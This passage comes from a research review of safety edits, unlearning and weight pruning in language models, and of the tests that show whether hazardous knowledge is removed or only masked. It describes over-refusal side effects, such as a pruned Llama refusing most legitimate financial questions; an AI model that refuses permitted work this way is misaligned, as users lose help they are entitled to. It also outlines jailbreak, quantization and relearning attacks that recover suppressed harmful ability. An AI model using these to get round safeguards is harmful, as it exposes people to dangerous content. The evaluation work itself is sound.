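This reduction can't be the whole explanation, because the contribution fell about as much for facts that the prefix failed to recover. The prefix also raised the average share of correct answers from 35.8% to 55.1% in models that had never been edited. Some of its effect may therefore come from better recall in general rather than from reversing the edit.

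In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) recovered old facts by setting some of the edited matrix's weights to zero. They trained a single mask to select these weights and used it for many different edits. For ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, zeroing 10% of the edited layer's weights made the model prefer the original answer in 82% of cases outside the mask's training data. Across three models and two editing methods, the figure ranged from 68% to 82%. The mask had never been trained on those answers, so the information must have survived in the rest of the matrix or elsewhere in the network.

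The researchers' explanation is that an edit overpowers the old fact. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the edited layer's contribution to the answer about 35 times as large as before. Attention in later layers then carried this signal forward, while the later feed-forward parts processed the text much as they had before the edit. When they applied the mask during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so the edits evidently depend on the weights the mask removes.

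Other methods have also recovered the old facts. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023) extracted supposedly deleted facts up to 89% of the time in some experiments, and *The Tokens Remember* (2026) often recovered the old answer by splitting the same words into different tokens.

Papers differ on how easily someone can undo an edit. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) reports restoring original answers from the edited weights alone, while *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) concludes from a preliminary analysis that undoing an edit is difficult without the original model. Holmov and colleagues used the original model to train their mask, but the mask then worked on new edits.

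These experiments concern facts, which have a definite old answer to look for, whereas a model can comply with a harmful request in many ways. DELMAN uses the same formula as MEMIT, so its edits probably also leave much of the old behaviour in place, but the factual experiments don't prove it.

### How well DELMAN blocks attacks

Wang, Weng and colleagues tested DELMAN on Llama-2-7B-chat, which has strong safety training, and Vicuna-7B, whose safety training is weaker. They used three automated jailbreak methods. Two search for wording that gets a harmful request past the model's defences, and the third rewrites the request. The requests were the 200 from HarmBench that they had also used for the edits, and 100 from each of three other datasets, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct.

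They compared DELMAN with LED, a method from *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* (2024) that fine-tunes selected layers instead of calculating an update, and with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices. The table shows the average success rate over all attacks and datasets, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of general usefulness in multi-turn conversations.

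| Model | Defence | Attack success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Vicuna-7B | none | 82.1% | 6.77 |
| | LoRA | 23.2% | 5.64 |
| | LED | 8.8% | 3.70 |
| | DELMAN | 6.7% | 6.84 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | none | 23.2% | 6.89 |
| | LoRA | 8.6% | 6.90 |
| | LED | 2.6% | 5.80 |
| | DELMAN | 0.1% | 6.31 |

DELMAN had the lowest attack success rate in both models, but it beat LED only narrowly in Vicuna. About two thirds of that gap comes from one attack on JailbreakBench, which succeeded 34% of the time against LED and 17% against DELMAN. LED did better than DELMAN against the attack that rewrites requests.

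The difference in usefulness is much larger, at least in Vicuna. Wang, Weng and colleagues had to reimplement LED from its description because no official code was available, so a different implementation might have done less damage. DELMAN's effect on usefulness also depends on the model. Llama-2 lost more than half a point, while the small gain in Vicuna could easily be noise.

One control suggests that much of the edit's protection may come from making the model more likely to refuse in general. The researchers repeated the edit in Llama-2, targeting the third-to-last word of each request instead of the harmful word. The one attack they tested succeeded 1% to 3% of the time across the four datasets, compared with 0% to 1% after the normal edit, but the model's MT-Bench score fell to 5.09. Targeting the harmful word therefore preserved more of the model's usefulness but was hardly necessary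 to block the attack.

This could also explain why edits for one kind of harm often reduced others. For example, an edit based on chemical and biological requests also protected Llama-2 against requests for misinformation. Wang, Weng and colleagues attribute this to overlapping keys, which would have the effect seen in the second row of the worked example. Their evidence is a two-dimensional projection of the keys of harmful words, but keys that are far apart in thousands of dimensions can look close in two.

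The DELMAN paper tested only further DELMAN edits as later weight changes. Llama-2 kept its earlier protection through four edits in a row, each using a category from a different dataset. The paper did not test fine-tuning the edited models, on harmful material or anything else. The low attack success rates therefore show that the edit resists certain prompts, but not whether a little training would bring the harmful answers back.

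### When harmless questions get refused

Over-editing means that an edit also changes answers it should have left alone. In a model edited for safety, this usually means refusing harmless questions. Lu and colleagues give the example of someone asking how to improve their aim with a slingshot. MT-Bench is a poor test of this because few ordinary conversations contain the words that DELMAN edits.

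Factual edits show why tying an output to a word is risky. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited a model to say that an actress's mother tongue was English, then asked it to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". It still answered "English". On one dataset, MEMIT edits in Llama-3-8B worked 98.2% of the time, but the model also gave the new answer to 69.4% of the negated prompts. On three other datasets, that second rate was 87.0%, 60.0% and 6.2%. If a refusal edit behaves the same way, the model might refuse someone who asks how to avoid making something dangerous.

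ToxEdit sends a prompt through an edited copy of the value matrix only if a classifier labels the prompt harmful. The classifier's input is the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. Lu and colleagues trained it on 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts and placed it at the layer where it best separated the two.

The researchers train the edited copy only to refuse, with no penalty for side effects, because harmless prompts should never reach it. Even with the routing, Llama-2's summarisation score fell from 22.29 to 19.37, and they think refusals may be the cause.

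Such routing hides the old association by design, since the original matrix stays in place, and it works only as well as its classifier does. When Lu and colleagues left jailbreak prompts out of the classifier's training data, the share of safe answers to new questions in new attack templates fell from 98.74% to 74.40%. Someone with access to the weights could also remove the classifier.

DELMAN has no separate classifier, but its formula partly serves the same purpose. The share s(k) determines how strongly the edit acts on each input, based on how much the input's key resembles the edited keys. However, DELMAN does not keep a complete copy of the old matrix. It overwrites the matrix only in the directions that the edited keys use.

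### Does an edit survive later fine-tuning?

Developers often fine-tune a model after editing it, for reasons unrelated to the edit. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (2026, first released in November 2025), Cheng, Youssef and colleagues tested how this affects edited facts. They covered 254 combinations of models, editing methods, datasets, numbers of edits and kinds of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data were general reasoning questions, not material meant to reverse the edits.

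Fine-tuning generally made earlier edits less reliable. In GPT-J edited 10,000 times with AlphaEdit, LoRA fine-tuning made 25.27% of the previously successful edits fail, which is the paper's headline figure. Other models lost more. In Llama-2, after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, the success rate fell from 93.23% to 50.45% with LoRA and to 24.36% when all weights were trained. But in GPT-J, training all weights after 1,000 MEMIT edits lowered the success rate only from 99.10% to 98.74%.

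The failure counts should be treated with some caution. In one case, the paper reports that the success rate fell by 66 points but that no successful edit failed, and these figures are hard to reconcile.

When fine-tuning erased an edit, the old answer did not always return. One edit had changed a person's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, but after fine-tuning the model answered "London". Likewise, a model that loses a safety edit in fine-tuning might not return to its original harmful answer. Still, Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that models forget edited facts much more readily than facts learned in pre-training.

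Fine-tuning can undo an edit without changing the edited weights. When Cheng and colleagues froze the edited layers of Llama-2 and trained only the others, the success rate of 1,000 edits fell from 100% to 60.3%. Either the earlier layers now produced different keys, or the later layers used the edited layers' output differently.

Wen and Zhang found that freezing the edited layers helps edits survive, while Cheng and colleagues report the opposite. The comparison by Cheng and colleagues is doubtful. They give a success rate of 90.55% for Llama-2 when all layers are trained, but elsewhere in the paper they give that figure for GPT-2 XL and figures between 48.60% and 56.90% for Llama-2. If the lower figures are correct, freezing the edited layers helped slightly.

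Both studies concern facts, and an edited refusal may be more or less durable than an edited fact. It could last longer because the model already knows how to refuse, but harmful fine-tuning would directly counteract it, unlike the reasoning questions in these experiments.

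## How can a test tell removal from masking?

A model that gives few harmful answers after unlearning may have lost the material or may still contain it, and scores meant to measure forgetting can mislead. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model that was asked which language an invented author writes in. After unlearning, the probability of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, and the overlap in wording with that answer from 1.00 to 0.20, but the new answer still contained the word "English". In another case, the model just repeated "always". Both would count as successful forgetting if judged only by the scores.

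To find out whether the material is still there, a tester has to try something that would bring it back if it were hidden. Recovering the material is convincing evidence that it was hidden only if the test could not have supplied it. If the test recovers nothing, the tester needs to know that the same test would have found the material in a model that still had it. Researchers mainly test by asking in new ways, reading the model's internal state with a probe, storing its weights less precisely, or retraining it a little.

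### Unlearning hazardous knowledge

Many of these tests use WMDP, a set of 3,668 public questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity (*The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Experts wrote questions about the precursors and components of dangerous knowledge, then removed the most sensitive ones. Li, Pan and colleagues kept 122 of the sensitive biology questions private. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, so WMDP seems to be a reasonable substitute for testing hazardous knowledge directly.

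The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent, which raises the usual loss, −log p, on the text to forget. This loss has no upper limit, so the training can keep pushing until the model produces only nonsense. Most versions therefore add ordinary training on text the model should keep:

L = −L_forget + α × L_keep

This combination is called gradient difference. A related method, negative preference optimization (NPO), adapts DPO by treating the text to forget as the rejected answer and leaving out the preferred answer.

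Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced, changes the model's internal state instead of its predictions. Let h(t) be the state after a chosen layer at token t of a hazardous text, and h(s) the state at token s of an ordinary text. RMU minimises the average of

‖h_new(t) − c × u‖² + α × ‖h_new(s) − h_old(s)‖²

Here u is a random direction fixed during training, and c sets how far to push. The first term replaces the state on hazardous text with something meaningless, and the second keeps the state on ordinary text unchanged. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows that pushing the state this way makes the model less confident about its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

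In Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But RMU usually trains only the chosen layer and the two before it, so any knowledge stored in the other layers' weights remains there.

### New prompts

If a model fails a direct question but answers a rephrased one that contains no hints, the information must still be in the model. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that questions requiring several facts often recovered more unlearned knowledge than direct questions did. Language also matters, as it did for edited refusals. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), unlearning in one language may not carry over to others, and can even reinforce harmful content in them.

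A failure to recover anything shows much less, because nobody can try every prompt. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for jailbreaks on one biology and one cybersecurity question. It succeeded against the original Yi-34B model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. They took this as a sign of resilience. However, people later got past RMU with attacks they wrote by hand, as Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

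Even when an attack with a long, computer-optimised prompt succeeds, the result is hard to interpret, because the prompt itself could in principle contain the answers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) discusses an attack that put 100 optimised tokens in front of each question and raised an RMU model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55%. Each token is one of about 32,000, so 100 tokens can hold 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits of information. The answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions take up about 1,300 × 0.55 × log₂ 4 = 1,430 bits.

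This is only a limit on what the text could hold. The search had used fewer than ten questions, so it is hard to see how it could have encoded answers to all the others. To show that a prefix could still carry answers, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the answers to the whole test, then used seven questions to optimise a prefix on that model. The same prefix raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. It may have carried over some of the answers or helped the original model retrieve information it already contained. Baser and colleagues also found that prefixes improved recall in unedited models.

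### Probes

A probe can find information that never reaches the output. Li and colleagues trained one on half of the WMDP questions to pick the right option from an RMU model's internal state, then tested it on the other half. At every layer, the probe did only slightly better than guessing. They took this as evidence that the knowledge was unrecoverable.

However, a probe reads the model's activations, not its weights, and RMU scrambles those activations. A fact can survive in the weights while the layers that would recall it receive meaningless input. Deeb and Roger make the same objection, noting that jailbreaks can still extract knowledge from RMU models when probes fail to find it.

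Even a successful probe doesn't show how easily the model can use the information. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports a probe that still scored a perfect 1.000 after the model was edited to suppress a memorised secret. One step of training on the secret restored it, but after 50 steps of training that didn't include the secret, its probability was still below 0.3%. The quick recovery is weak evidence of masking on its own, because the training supplied the secret. Together with the probe's score, it suggests masking, though of a kind that would survive some unrelated fine-tuning.

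### Storing the weights less precisely

Companies often round a model's weights so that it needs less memory, which is known as quantization. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that rounding can bring back material that a model had apparently forgotten. With N bits per weight, simple rounding replaces a weight w by

Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

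If the largest weight in a group is 200, the rounded values are 25 apart with 4 bits and about 1.56 apart with 8 bits. With 4 bits, weights of 3 and 4 both become 0. If unlearning changes every weight by 1, only about one weight in 25 rounds to a different 4-bit value, while nearly two thirds round to a different 8-bit value. Rounding to 4 bits can therefore erase most of the unlearning and leave a model much like the rounded original.

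Zhang and colleagues tested this on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels, not on hazardous knowledge. They started with models fine-tuned on these texts, applied unlearning, and compared the results with models fine-tuned without the texts to be forgotten. The table shows how closely each model's continuations of passages from the novels matched the real text, where 100 is a perfect match.

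| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Gradient ascent, training on other text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At full precision, the two models with a KL penalty look almost exactly like the one trained without the novels, but after rounding to 4 bits they no longer resemble it. Across the methods that try to preserve the model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the "forgotten" knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding.

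Recovery after simple rounding is strong evidence of masking. Simple rounding uses only the model's existing weights, so it can't teach the model a passage from a novel. It also didn't improve the model that had never trained on those passages.

A model that passes the test may still contain the material. Gradient ascent alone passed because it had ruined the model, which also scored zero on the knowledge it was supposed to keep. Any large enough change to the weights will also survive rounding, whether it removes the material or only blocks it. But even a much smaller loss of precision can weaken some unlearning. In *ReLearn* (2025), changing from one 16-bit number format to another with fewer significant digits reduced a measure of forgetting by 9.7% for gradient ascent and 18.2% for NPO.

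### Retraining the model a little

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compared how fast a model that had unlearned some material and a model trained without it could learn that material. The model unlearned with RMU regained the original model's performance on the material within 50 training steps, while the model trained on strictly filtered data needed 350. RMU had evidently left in place most of what the model needed for that performance.

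Few researchers have a filtered model to compare with, and without one it is hard to say whether 50 steps is fast. They can instead retrain on so little material that it could hardly teach the answers. In an experiment that Feng and colleagues cite, retraining an RMU model on five samples from outside the material to be forgotten raised its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes recoveries from harmless data to shared sentence structure, and *Erase or Hide?* (2025) argues that unlearning trains some neurons to suppress the material instead of removing it. Another reason for the speed, according to a theorem in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), is that retraining quickly reverses changes along the directions in which the model's state varies most.

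If a relearning attack recovers nothing, the model may be too damaged to learn. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran such an attack on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. A version unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy. Some others seemed to resist the attack, but changes in how they represented general concepts showed that they had collapsed.

### Deeb and Roger's experiment

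Suppose a model is trained to unlearn the dates of a thousand unrelated events, then retrained on the correct dates of 800 of them. The other 200 dates can't be inferred from those 800, so a model that had lost them all would still have to guess. If the model now gets the 200 right, their dates were still in the weights, and the retraining only undid whatever was blocking them.

Deeb and Roger built their test on this idea. They define removal using mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let Y be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, θ the trained weights, and U the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete if

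I(U(θ); Y) = 0

In other words, if the organization had been founded in 1949 and the training text had said so, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different. Nobody can measure this directly for a large model, so the test estimates it in three steps:

1. Unlearn a set of independent facts, using ordinary sentences that state them.
2. Fine-tune the model on four fifths of the facts, as multiple-choice questions.
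3. Test it on the remaining fifth.

They mainly used Llama 3 8B and four datasets. One contains the years of major 20th-century events. Another uses MMLU questions, grouped into subject categories with little in common. The third is a version of WMDP cut from 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785, without near-duplicates or questions that test a shared skill. Llama had learned the facts in these three during pre-training. The fourth pairs random names with random birth years, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. For each dataset, they retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on the other 157.

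They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on sentences with wrong answers. They set the strength of each so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. They then calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For the three pre-trained datasets, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Most of the information had been hidden, not removed.

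The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because it includes correct guesses. Suppose the original model scores 70% after retraining. A model that knows nothing would score 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%. That is 81% of the way from guessing to the original model's score, so most of the knowledge would still have survived.

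Making unlearning more aggressive doesn't guarantee that it removes knowledge rather than hiding it. On the historical dates, accuracy after retraining stayed high even when Deeb and Roger used RMU so aggressively that the model's performance on other material collapsed. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) argues that such damage is itself the problem, because unlearning in its experiments could become reversible after a disruption of as little as 0.1%.

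### The birthdays that did not come back

For the random birthdays, by contrast, the recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. If the original model got 90% of the birthdays right, a recovery rate of 35% corresponds to a score of 31.5%. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after retraining. On this test, the two methods appear to have removed the facts, but RMU does not, because its recovery rate was still high.

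In an earlier version of the paper, the model had recovered the birthdays too. A reviewer asked about duplicate names, and Deeb and Roger found that some names appeared more than once with different birth years. When they replaced the duplicates and reran the experiment, most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and wrong answers.

A separate experiment suggests that retraining can bring back hidden facts even when they are random and unconnected, as these birthdays are. The researchers taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then applied gradient difference to the second half only, so whatever the first half had learned was still there. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on birthdays the model was meant to keep was 82%. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays raised accuracy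 on the others to 83%. The researchers hid the birthdays in an artificial way, so the result may not hold for facts hidden in other ways.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model superficially and is therefore easier to reverse. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that process images and text, where unlearning destroyed fine-tuned knowledge of invented people and places much faster than pre-trained knowledge of real ones. But the fine-tuned facts in both studies were invented, and they may have been easier to remove because invented facts have fewer links to the rest of what a model knows. Separating the two explanations would require putting invented facts into the pre-training text.

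Fine-tuned material isn't always easy to remove either, since the Harry Potter passages that came back after rounding were also learned in fine-tuning. Still, the result casts doubt on a procedure that Shankar and colleagues describe as standard, in which researchers fine-tune a model on a controlled dataset and then make it unlearn part of that data. Success on this test may be weak evidence that a method can remove dangerous knowledge learned in pre-training.

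### Does the test supply the answers?

Feng and colleagues argue that unlearning tests can overestimate or underestimate what a model still knows. Retraining meant to reveal leftover knowledge may instead teach the model that knowledge. They showed this with TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors, and Phi-1.5, a small model released before the benchmark existed. Fine-tuning Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions from TOFU made it significantly better at other questions from the same set, though it could not have known any of the answers beforehand. The questions evidently share cues that help a model choose the right option.

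The result also depends on the answer format. A tester can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D, or of the full text of the four answers. Retraining restored most of the original accuracy on WMDP's biology questions when testers compared letters, but not when they compared full answers, especially after NPO. The optimised prefixes gave 53.9% accuracy when the model chose a letter but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer. In another comparison, Feng and colleagues searched for short additions to the prompt that produced the right answer. When the model had to write out the answer, the search tended to work better on the NPO model than on the original, as if unlearning had strengthened the knowledge.

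They recommend that testers limit how much information a test can put into the model, and report results for several answer formats.

Deeb and Roger's design deals with the first objection better than most. Their facts are meant to be independent, and the model that had never seen the birthdays gained little from retraining. But they could run this control only on the birthdays, because every available version of Llama had already learned the historical dates and the academic facts. Shared cues in those questions could have inflated the scores. The original model goes through the same retraining, so cues would raise both of the accuracies that the recovery rate compares, but they would help a model that had forgotten the answers more. Cues might explain a few points of the 88% recovery rate, but they would have to be very strong to explain all of it.

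The design only partly addresses the objection about formats. The researchers used sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for testing, so the recovery doesn't depend on repeating the wording used for unlearning. But they also used multiple-choice questions for retraining, so the 88% measures how well a model picks the right option. A model may be able to do that without being able to explain the answer.

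A small re-examination in 2026 examined this gap in unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Unlearning had shifted the model's internal state, and the study removed the average direction of that shift. This raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 28.0% to 53.9% for RMU, and from 34.3% to 57.9% for a variant of RMU. The model then wrote out its reasoning on questions where the intervention had changed its answer. Only 40% of the recovered answers for RMU, and 47% for the variant, seemed genuine, in that the reasoning supported the correct option. For the rest, the reasoning contradicted itself, made no sense or did not support the choice.

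For comparison, only 63% and 60% of the answers that were correct all along seemed genuine, so much of the incoherence came from damage that unlearning had already done. The samples were also small. Accuracy probably overstates how much usable knowledge came back, but not by nearly enough to suggest that all of it had been removed.

The same work also provides some of the best evidence against re-teaching. Fine-tuning the RMU model on school mathematics problems, which can't teach virology, raised its biology accuracy from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original model's 73.2%, while its MMLU accuracy fell by about three points. Fine-tuning also raised the biology accuracy of the model unlearned with gradient difference, from 26.4% to 54.1%, but its MMLU accuracy rose from 24.9% to 54.7%, so the fine-tuning had probably repaired general damage to the model.

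### The shape of the internal state

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, look for hidden knowledge without retraining the model or generating any text. Their idea is that questions about a familiar subject should all shift the model's state in a similar way. For each question, they replace the identifying names with others and subtract the state for the anonymous version from the state for the original:

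Δv = h(question) − h(anonymous question)

They divide the questions into ten groups and average these differences within each. They then scale the averages to length one and calculate the mean squared distance between them. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2 × their cosine similarity, so it is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles. A low value should mean that the model contains knowledge of the subject.

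The method separated questions about Harry Potter from questions about TOFU's invented authors in all ten models tested, with an average distance 1.2 higher for the invented authors. But the Harry Potter questions concern one fictional world, while TOFU covers many unconnected people, so some of the scatter could come from that variety rather than from the models' lack of information about the authors.

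Peleg and colleagues then applied five unlearning methods to three models and compared the geometry with the success of four kinds of attack. In one Llama model, gradient ascent reduced the overlap with the original answers to zero but left the geometry almost unchanged, which suggests masking. But gradient ascent was also the only method that consistently kept the success of one attack, steering the internal state, close to chance in all three models. That suggests removal, and it isn't clear which result is more reliable.

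The correlations between geometry and recovery were moderate, and their sign depended on the attack. More scatter correlated with less recovery when the attacker put examples in the prompt (−0.51), but related measures of spread correlated with more recovery from automated prompt searches (0.45) and from steering (0.48). No measure reliably predicted the fourth attack, in which the attacker tries to detect whether a text was in the training data. Examples in the prompt recovered almost nothing on average with any unlearning method, which makes the negative correlation less useful. A developer who saw a more scattered state after unlearning could not tell from that alone whether the knowledge had become harder or easier to recover.

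## Can a model lose the ability to comply and keep the knowledge?

A model can lose much of its ability to write harmful answers and still know most of what those answers would contain. The best evidence comes from pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero, usually to make the model smaller. In work first released in April 2026, researchers used a pruning method called B-TAP to find the weights a model needs to comply with harmful requests. Their main experiments covered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct.

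Setting roughly one in every 100,000 to 200,000 weights to zero made harmful answers much rarer, even with refusal disabled. The edited models could still recognise a harmful request and explain what was wrong with it. Fine-tuning them on 30 harmful examples brought many of the harmful answers back.

### Choosing which weights to remove

Zeroing billions of weights one at a time and measuring the effect of each would take far too long, so B-TAP estimates the effect. Let L be the loss on a harmful answer, −log of the probability the model gives it. The score of a weight w is

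s(w) = w × ∂L/∂w

The derivative is the rate at which the loss changes as w increases. Setting w to zero changes w by −w, so the loss changes by about −w × ∂L/∂w, which is −s(w). If the score is negative, setting the weight to zero raises the loss and makes the harmful answer less likely.

| Weight | Derivative | Score | Change in loss if zeroed | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
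| 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 | falls by 9.5% |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 | falls by 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | rises by 10.5% |

The third weight suppressed the harmful answer, so a method that used only the size of the score, and not its sign, might remove that weight and make the model more harmful. The estimate also treats each weight separately, so it can miss weights that can substitute for each other.

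B-TAP has three steps:

1. Score every weight on 412 harmful answers, which a version of the same model wrote with its refusal disabled.
2. Score every weight again on 412 ordinary instructions and answers, this time ignoring the sign, because a weight with a large effect in either direction may matter for ordinary use.
3. Take the weights with the most negative harmful scores, drop those that rank high on the ordinary text, and set the rest to zero.

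The researchers tuned the two cut-offs for each model. In Llama, they started from the 0.004% of weights that contributed most to harmful answers and protected the 0.07% that mattered most for ordinary text. Across the models, they removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights. In a model with eight billion weights, 0.001% is 80,000.

### Harmful answers without refusal

A pruned model might give fewer harmful answers just because it refuses more often. To rule this out, the researchers got around refusal by supplying the first words of a harmful answer and by removing the weights that refusal depends on. They scored the results with StrongREJECT, an automated grader that gives 0 to a refusal or a harmless answer and 1 to a fully compliant harmful one.

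When they supplied only the opening words, pruning lowered Llama's score from 0.55 to 0.04. When they also disabled refusal, the unpruned Llama scored 0.79, and pruning could cut this by 97% while lowering accuracy on trivia questions by at most ten percentage points. Pruning reduced the score by 97% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 92% for the larger one.

Those figures are favourable because they come from the requests the researchers used to choose their settings. Pruning worked less well on HEx-PHI, a separate set of requests about malware, hate speech, privacy and other harms. When both ways around refusal were used, Llama scored 0.35 after pruning, down from 0.67. After pruning, the smaller Qwen model scored 0.13 and the larger one 0.46. Pruning therefore weakened something other than refusal, but it left a good deal of harmful ability in two of the three models.

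The effect depends on which weights are pruned. When the researchers pruned random weights of similar size, with the same number in each matrix, neither harmful answers nor ordinary abilities changed. Pruning the next-highest-ranked weights instead of the top ones reduced harmful answers, but by less, especially when refusal was disabled.

The weights also seem to support harmful answers in general. The researchers found weights using requests from one category of harm, excluding any that also belonged to a second category. Pruning those weights made harmful answers rarer in the second category too. The weights found from different kinds of harm also overlapped more with each other than with the weights for answering trivia questions.

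*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) provides similar evidence using a different method. It chooses which weights to prune without using gradients, and reports substantially fewer unsafe answers with minimal loss of usefulness.

Pruning worked well against most other attacks. When the researchers translated the requests into nine languages and added a role-playing instruction, pruning lowered the harmfulness score by more than 99% in all three models. The main exception was an attack that fills the prompt with made-up exchanges in which an assistant complies. With 16 such exchanges, the pruned Llama scored 0.245 and the unpruned one 0.218. With 256, the pruned Llama scored 0.239 and the unpruned one 0.425. Both pruned Qwen models stayed below 0.05. In Llama at least, examples in the prompt could bring back some of the harmful behaviour without any change to the weights.

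### What pruning costs

The models mostly kept their ordinary abilities. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in the smaller Qwen model, and average scores on a set of reasoning tests fell by four or five points.

However, general tests can miss damage close to the target. The researchers also asked the models for legitimate financial advice, a subject where some requests are harmful but most are not. Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models still answered nearly all the questions, but the smaller one's responses now began with an apology 73% of the time and the larger one's 46% of the time.

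*Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that pruning whole components can disable or even reverse the mechanism behind a behaviour while standard test results look normal. B-TAP removes scattered weights instead, but the finding is still a reason not to treat good benchmark scores as proof that everything else is intact.

Some of the harmless answers were also incoherent. With refusal disabled, one pruned model repeated a single letter and another got stuck in a loop. The edits that Dong and colleagues studied often made models repetitive in general, whereas this pruning mostly damaged answers on harmful subjects. Answers to trivia questions stayed about as coherent as before.

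### Producing harm and understanding it

The researchers distinguish between producing a harmful answer, refusing, detecting that a request is harmful, and explaining why it is harmful. They tested all four before and after pruning the weights for producing harmful answers. The table shows results for three of them.

| Measure | Llama, before | after | Qwen 14B, before | after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
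| Harmfulness of answers (0–1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests recognised as harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

The models lost nearly all their ability to produce harmful answers on this test but kept most of their ability to recognise and explain harm. However, Llama labelled almost a third of harmless requests as harmful, and the score for Qwen's explanations dropped by more than a point.

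These figures also depend on help from the researchers, who supplied the first ten tokens of an explanation, or a neutral opening when the model only had to answer yes or no. Without this help, both pruned models refused nearly every request to explain why something was harmful. Pruning left the models' understanding in place but made them refuse these requests more often.

Removing refusal had the opposite effect. Depending on the method, Llama's refusal rate fell from 85% to 6–11%, and Qwen's fell from 100% to 4–19%. Both models then complied fluently. So a model can lose either refusal or the ability to produce harmful answers and keep the other. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and take it as evidence that two abilities depend at least partly on different mechanisms.

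Understanding is less cleanly separate from refusal. After the more aggressive refusal-removal method, Qwen's explanations were fluent but often wrong. For example, one explanation was that a request about pirating software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" is ambiguous.

Refusal also seems to be controlled at one point in the network, while harmful production is spread over much of it. Removing refusal weights from five to seven neighbouring layers worked as well as removing them from every layer. For harmful production, the researchers had to prune half of Llama's layers to match the effect of pruning them all, and in the Qwen models no continuous block covering half the layers was enough.

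Studies of models' internal states partly support this picture. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Pushing a model's state along the harmfulness direction could make it interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing its judgment of the request. *HARC* (2026) also reports separable directions. Its method trains models to link them more closely, because jailbreaks can suppress them before the model starts to answer.

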